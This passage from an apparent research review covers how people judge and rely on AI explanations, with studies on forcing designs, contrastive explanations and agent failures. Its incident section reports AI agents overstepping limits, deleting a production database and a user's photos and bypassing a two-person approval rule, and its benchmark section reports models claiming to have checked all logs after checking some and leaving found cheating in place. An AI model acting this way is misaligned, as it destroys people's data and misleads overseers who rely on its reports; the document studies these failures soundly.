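An assessor can ask the same questions about an AI. AI Frontiers imagines a hospital dashboard that labels a patient "low risk" because it misses a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. The assessor would first look at the patient's data without the label and write down what a good system should output. They would then uncover the label, see that it was wrong, and go back through the record to find where a careful nurse would have judged the patient differently. For the last question, they might decide to test the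 dashboard on patients whose blood pressure or oxygen level had changed equally slowly.

Writing down the expected result first is important because almost any output can look reasonable to someone who has already seen it. The structure also makes the assessor look beyond the single case. People who aren't looking for a failure may stop at the first example that works, as in the study of robots' rules.

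The StarCraft training was a form of after-action review. Participants could see the causes of each action and a chart of the AI's predicted performance, which they could compare with what happened. The improvement after training is encouraging, but it's unclear how much came from the review itself, since participants also had new explanations and an experimenter to guide them.

An after-action review can only examine what has happened. If the recordings contain no failures, even a thorough assessor may find nothing to learn from. The review therefore works best alongside a method like Joint Activity Testing, which deliberately includes cases where the AI misleads people.

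### When one outcome follows many decisions

Reviewing what happened gets harder when a result depends on a series of decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use for defense, and another how many to use for attack.

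Players made a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw their final score at the end. A player who lost could have received 14 recommendations and had to work out which were bad. The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players.

The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored highest when they sent defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defensive AI recommended sending several immediately. The timing of the attack mattered less.

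After a bad result, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same defensive strategy. After a good result, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Players also became more cautious in general after heavy losses. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people often blamed the wrong decision. A player may have held back attacking aircraft to give the carrier more protection, when it would have been better to delay the defence.

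The researchers inferred this from how people played. They also asked players about the AIs' mistakes but did not analyse the answers, so some players may have understood the problem and changed the attack for another reason. The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. Because everyone saw the score at the end, the study can't show whether earlier feedback would have led to better choices.

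Even so, it shows why experience may not be enough to teach people an AI's error boundary. Bansal's participants could connect each penalty with one recommendation, but a player in the naval game could draw the wrong lesson from a defeat.

### What incident reports can tell testers

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, may take many steps before anyone checks their work. To test how people will fail with agents, testers need to know which kinds of failure to include. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) compiles a list of them from real incidents.

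The researchers started with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents, which are based largely on news reports. They selected 695 in which a deployed agent had caused a problem for the people using or encountering it. They defined agents broadly, and 453 of these incidents involved systems with low autonomy, such as chatbots whose users saw every response. Two of the researchers grouped the incidents by what had gone wrong between the person and the agent, and revised the groups until they had 12 types of failure.

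All 12 types occurred at both low and high autonomy, but they took different forms. A user can often read a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, whereas an agent may have done the damage before the user sees the mistake. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

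Asking for a person's approval may not prevent this. An agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule that two people had to approve such changes. It then took an online service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Other lists of AI failures rest on different evidence. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft's security testers identified possible failures by thinking through threats, while another group studied records of AI agents working with one another. Threat analysis can identify failures that have never happened, but it can't show that they occur in practice. Incident reports cover only real failures that someone noticed and made public.

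The list of failure types may be more complete than the collection of incidents it is based on. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the other unselected records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, or around a quarter of the total. But none of the 23 required adding a new failure type to the list.

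The numbers don't measure how common each type is in everyday use, and harm that makes the news is probably overrepresented. The reports also often leave out what the user could see or do at the time. Testers can best use the list as a set of situations to recreate. For example, they could give someone an agent that exceeds its instructions and test whether the person notices in time to stop it.

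### Failures that begin with the AI

Some failures start before the user has anything to judge, because the AI misses a problem or detects one but doesn't address it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models for such failures in November. The benchmark has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, medical cases and coding problems. In most tasks, a scripted teammate creates a difficulty, for example by withholding an important fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut.

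The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the information, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability. On the same tasks, the models scored 20 to 47 percentage points lower in a team with the difficulty than in a team without it.

The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. They did much worse at noticing what a teammate needed. In one task, the model was a buyer for a university when a supplier announced a price rise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected its own orders, but never checked whether colleagues had orders with the same supplier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked, found an order belonging to a colleague on leave, and saved £1,677 by placing it early. But in a hospital scheduling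 task, Opus caught a problem on a colleague's list that Astra missed.

An explanation of Opus's purchases would not have revealed the mistake, because it could have given an accurate reason for every order the model placed without mentioning the one it overlooked. Across all 19 models, there were 872 failures to take initiative, and the model showed any sign of having noticed the need in only 12% of them.

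In other failures, the model pointed out a problem but didn't fix it. Some tasks asked a model to take over work in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. The leading models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same work themselves. Sometimes a model reported the cheating but left it in place. A user who read the model's messages carefully might catch this kind of failure, but would have to realise that the model could report a problem without fixing it.

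Another failure appeared only in larger teams. In one test, each teammate submitted code with a log of its test results, and one teammate had deleted evidence of a forbidden change. The researchers counted how often a model checked only some of the logs, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about all the logs. In the combined results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, this happened in none of the runs with one or four teammates, but in 74% of those with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra checked all sixteen logs every time.

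The teammates in these tests were scripts and other AI models, so the results don't show how often the same failures would occur with people. Some of the scoring is also debatable. In negotiations, the benchmark usually counted giving in to a teammate's demands as a failure, although the leading models' deals still averaged 95% of the best possible joint score.

The test with the logs suggests that someone supervising an AI agent can check a record of the files it opened, which would immediately show whether it had skipped any. A report on sixteen logs reads the same whether the model opened all of them or only four, and asking the model to explain its conclusion may just produce a more detailed version of the report.

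## How should explanations be designed and tested?

People often accept an AI's recommendation without thinking much about the explanation beside it. Designers have tried to change this by delaying or dropping the recommendation, rewriting the explanation to address the reader's likely mistake, or letting people explore and ask questions. These changes have produced some gains in experiments, but few in the accuracy of people's decisions.

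### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes someone think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes. With an AI, the simplest version is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's.

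*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

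| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. Forcing therefore worked partly by making people more willing to reject any advice. That could still be worthwhile where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

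Even with forcing, people did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so it isn't clear that committing to an answer works better than a short wait. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. In the apartment experiments, giving an estimate first seemed to help people who could see the model's formula, but other parts of the procedure had changed too.

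Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, and they were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Making people ask for advice may be a particularly weak safeguard. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people answered questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people requested the advice or it appeared automatically. People with access were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people with access more cautious, but still much less cautious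 than people without it.

### Explaining why the obvious answer is wrong

Most explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice. If the reader had a different answer in mind, the list may not explain what was wrong with that answer. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one answer instead of another. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a system that guesses which other answer the reader is likely to have in mind. Participants in their study had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for a fictional person.

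1. An AI chooses an exercise.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts which other exercise people would be most likely to pick.
3. The system compares the two exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and keeps only the points on which they differ.
4. A language model turns those points into a few sentences.

The third step uses weights learned from an exercise expert's choices:

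Difference on one point = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

A positive result favours the AI's choice. For example, Natalie is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists all the ways pilates suits her, including the low intensity and the group classes. A contrastive explanation compares the two options: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

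The 628 participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 with help, then for five more without help. The AI was right about 71% of the time. The study measured learning by participants' scores in the last round, adjusted for their scores in the first.

| | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 56% | 47% |
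| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted answer than from ordinary explanations. Those who saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41%, which suggests that predicting the likely mistake matters, but the difference between the two kinds of contrast was only marginally significant. The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with an AI's help, but not from the group without it.

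Contrastive explanations did not improve the decisions people made with the AI, and people would have done better to copy its answers. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help were right 14% of the time, the same as if they had picked one of the seven exercises at random. People without its help were right 29% of the time. People followed wrong advice 58% of the time with both ordinary and contrastive explanations.

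Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the predicted human answer shown as the alternative was wrong too. In practice, the predicted answer would sometimes be right, and the explanation would then give reasons against it. Seeing the right answer might help people, or the reasons against it might lead them to reject it.

Answering first had reduced overreliance with the meals, but it did not do so here. People who gave their own answer and then read an argument against it followed wrong advice 59% of the time. The researchers suspect that criticism of a person's own answer is especially persuasive. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast before answering.

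Contrastive explanations therefore seem most useful for training people. But the last round came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the learning lasts.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Another way to stop people copying an AI's answer is to withhold it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a framework called evaluative AI. Under this framework, a system might show a doctor the two most likely possibilities for a patient's disease and offer evidence for and against each, without choosing between them. The doctor decides which evidence to look at.

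*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the framework's evidence component with 375 participants in Germany. Participants read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The evidence was Shapley values, shown as bars and described in text.

The estimates were scored as follows:

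Brier score = average of (estimated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if they didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| | Average Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
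| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in scores were not statistically significant. With only four estimates per person, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but the group that Kornowicz expected to do best had the worst average. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both sides of the evidence every time.

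The AI scored 0.178, not much better than people without help, so even good use of its evidence might not have improved people's estimates much. When asked how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three of the facts on average, and those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6. Perhaps the evidence replaced some of their own thinking, though they may have just described the AI instead.

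Earlier that year, an experiment by Le and colleagues had found the opposite. Kornowicz reports that evidence without a recommendation helped people judge whether house prices were low, medium or high, and did not slow them down. That task involved six facts instead of 20, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Either difference could explain the better result. If showing evidence from the start explains it, then letting people choose what to look at, which is central to Miller's proposal, may be a weakness.

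### Letting people explore and ask questions

Interactive explanations let people try out their own ideas about a model. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested them on predicting outcomes for criminal defendants and guessing people's professions from short biographies. Participants could move a slider to make a defendant older, or delete a word from a biography, and see whether the AI's prediction changed. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction with the important features highlighted.

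People found the interactive help more useful for predictions about defendants, but it didn't make them more accurate on any of the tasks. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason. People with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and colleagues worry that exploring a model may reinforce people's existing biases. Someone who believes age matters will probably try the age slider first, and any change in the output will look like confirmation.

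A conversation could do better, because the system could correct misunderstandings as they arose, but there is little evidence for this so far. Kornowicz mentions a 2024 study by Spatola in which guidance from an AI chatbot did not improve people's results.

In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one-off explanations with a continuing dialogue, in which a system explains a decision, takes feedback, updates its explanation, and passes disputes to the people responsible. Suppose the bank's system tells Ben that it refused his loan because of a missed payment, and he replies that he paid on time. The system would record his objection, show him where the information came from, and send the case to a member of staff. A regulator could later inspect the record.

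Herrera and colleagues base the proposal on a review of 50 documented harms from AI, which they sort into six groups. They present it as a position and have not tested it. The best argument for it is that one decision fits many rules, and a follow-up question can eliminate some of them. The argument holds only if people ask the right questions, and the slider experiments give some reason to doubt that they will.

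The proposal also has a different aim from most of the experiments, because Ben could get a mistake corrected without learning to predict the model. A fair test would measure how many wrong decisions people got reversed. It would also need to check whether a longer conversation gave the system more chances to talk people out of valid complaints. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody appears to have tested whether cognitive forcing protects people from manipulative design in long AI conversations.

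### Pairing explanations

A study led by Yueqing Xuan found that people tend to fill in what an explanation leaves out. In a later paper, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025), Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose adding a second explanation that covers the gap most likely to mislead.

Their example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. A list of important features ranks cholesterol first, so a patient may assume that lowering cholesterol is enough to get a low-risk result. A counterfactual explanation shows that a small drop in blood pressure and more exercise would produce that result. On its own, the counterfactual could suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, but the list prevents that mistake.

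To choose a pair, they suggest estimating how much the second explanation adds:

New information = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

The overlap should be small, so that the reader doesn't read the same thing twice, but not zero, or the reader won't see how the two are connected. These are guidelines more than measurements, because the paper doesn't settle on one way to count the information in an explanation. It could depend on the explanation's length, the number of features or the number of new ideas.

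The researchers leave tests with users to future work. One risk is that people will see a contradiction. A patient who reads "cholesterol matters most" beside "change your blood pressure and exercise" may wonder which to believe. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that conflicting explanations confuse people and can make them distrust or reject the system. Two methods can disagree even when both describe the model faithfully, because they describe slightly different aspects of it. A designer would therefore need to explain how the two parts fit together, which would give users more to read.

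### Testing the decision people will really make

An explanation design can appear to work in one test but not in another. Many researchers use a proxy task, a convenient substitute for the real task, such as predicting the AI's output. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with real decisions.

Both experiments used the same 24 pictures of food and an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the correct answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, most with the AI's advice. The explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

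| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who used only the proxy task would have concluded that the two explanations worked equally well and that people preferred the pictures of similar plates. On the real task, people preferred the list of ingredients but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see when pictures of fries appear beside the picture of churros. Neither the prediction scores nor people's preferences on the real task would have shown the designer which explanation better exposed mistakes.

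The researchers think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can ignore it when making their own. They found a hint of this when they asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, so thinking aloud, a common way of testing software, may change the behaviour it is meant to observe.

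The study doesn't show that prediction tests are useless. Its proxy task was a weak test of prediction. The AI was right 75% of the time and people could see the correct answer, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would give that answer would have scored about 75%. Participants averaged only 64%. Someone who wants to know whether people can foresee an AI's behaviour should still test their predictions.

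The choice of test cases also matters. Researchers usually test an AI on cases similar to its training data, where it performs best. Liu and colleagues also included unfamiliar cases, for example by training a model on defendants aged 25 and over and then adding younger people to the test. The model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the unfamiliar defendants, and the gap between the AI and the people it advised narrowed. A test without such cases may underestimate what people contribute.

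### How much could an explanation help?

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, people may have used it badly, or it may have contained nothing that could help them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to distinguish these two possibilities. They calculate the best score an ideal reader could achieve, then compare real people's scores with it. The ideal reader knows how often each kind of case has each outcome and always makes the best choice given the information available.

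In an invented example, a loan officer has to predict which of 100 applicants will repay, knowing only whether each has a high income and whether each has a clean payment record.

| Applicants | Number | Will repay | Best prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, clean record | 30 | 27 | Repay | 27 |
| High income, missed payment | 20 | 12 | Repay | 12 |
| Low income, clean record | 20 | 14 | Repay | 14 |
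| Low income, missed payment | 30 | 6 | Default | 24 |

Without the files, the ideal reader would predict "repay" for everyone and be right 59 times, because 59 applicants will repay. With the files, the ideal reader would be right 77 times, which is the most that anyone with only this information can expect.

Now the bank adds an AI that uses the same two facts and gives an explanation such as "Refused because of low income and a missed payment". The ceiling is still 77, because the explanation only repeats the income and payment record that the ideal reader has already seen. Guo and colleagues prove that the ceiling stays the same for any explanation computed from the AI's output and facts the reader can already see.

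But real loan officers may fall well below the ceiling. If they get 65 right without the explanation and 70 with it, the explanation has closed 5 points of the 12-point gap between them and the ideal reader. It gave them no new facts, but it may have drawn their attention to a missed payment they would have overlooked. An explanation can therefore help even if it doesn't let anyone check the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld on this point.

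The method can also measure how much information an explanation contains by itself. Suppose an explanation revealed only whether each applicant had missed a payment. An ideal reader without the files would predict "repay" for the 50 with clean records and "default" for the other 50. That gives 41 + 32 = 73 correct predictions, so the explanation contains most of the useful information in the file. But a loan officer who already weighs missed payments carefully would gain little from it. The researchers therefore recommend first recording people's decisions without explanations, then calculating what the explanation could add to them.

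They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, most of the explanations of beer and book reviews contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using, so the calculation would have predicted the disappointing result. In the other experiment, on fake hotel reviews, people were poor judges without help, and explanations could add more useful information. Highlighting important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than what the highlights revealed about the model.

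The ceiling is harder to calculate for real cases. No two reviews are the same, so researchers have to group similar ones to estimate how often each group is fake, and the ceiling they calculate depends on how they group them. They also need to know which reviews are actually fake. The ceiling applies only to a particular set of information. If the AI uses records that a loan officer can't see, an explanation that reveals something about those records could raise the ceiling.

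### Language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test explanations on language models instead. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues had a language model judge from explanations whether a second model had been trained on toxic comments.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, shows how such a test can go wrong. The stand-ins had to predict how another model would label texts, such as the profession it would assign to a biography. The model mislabeled half of the texts, so a stand-in that always gave the true label would score 50%.

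On several datasets, stand-ins scored over 70% when they had only a description of the task and the names of the labels. To reach 70%, they had to match the model's correct answers and at least 40% of its mistakes. They had seen no examples of the model's behaviour, so they were probably making similar mistakes when they labelled the texts themselves. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

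Even a misleading explanation made little difference. In one set of biographies, one method described the concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". The stand-in averaged 71% with both.

Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing the names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the stand-in has to learn what they mean. But then an explanation can score well just by showing which name each label replaced. The researchers tested a dummy explanation that did only this, for instance by linking "Class 0" with "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the model made its decisions.

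They recommend including a dummy like this in every such test, along with several different stand-ins and tasks that a language model can't easily solve alone. Their stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but that could make them worse stand-ins for people, who gained far less than software did from GPT-4's explanations. A language model may be useful for discarding weak designs cheaply, but the rest still need testing on people.

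### The right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to explanations of some automated decisions, but a person who uses that right may have to rely on a single letter. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk.

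The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their personal data the system used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

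The experiments support the Court's view of formulas, since many people in the study by Slack and colleagues could not work through a short formula even with a worksheet. The Court's alternative is essentially a counterfactual explanation, but in Xuan's earlier experiment people often misread counterfactuals and usually failed to recognise what the explanations left out. A rejected applicant who reads "You would have been accepted with an income of 35,000" might reasonably conclude that 35,000 is always enough, and be refused again after missing another payment.

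But the law is also meant to let people challenge a decision, and they may not need to predict the system to do that. If Ben reads in the letter that he missed a payment in March, he can check his bank statement. He may not have known that the bank held this record, so the letter can give him new information, whereas the loan officer had already read the file before seeing the explanation. Ben is also likely to read the letter more carefully than someone paid a few dollars to judge a stranger's application would.

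A lay reader could probably use such a letter to find a wrong fact. Finding an unfair rule would be much harder, because every fact in the letter could be correct and Ben would see only how the rule applied to him. None of the experiments described here tested people on decisions about their own lives. Researchers could test this directly by sending applicants letters in the form the Court describes, some based on a false record and others on an unfair rule, and counting how many people notice each kind of mistake.
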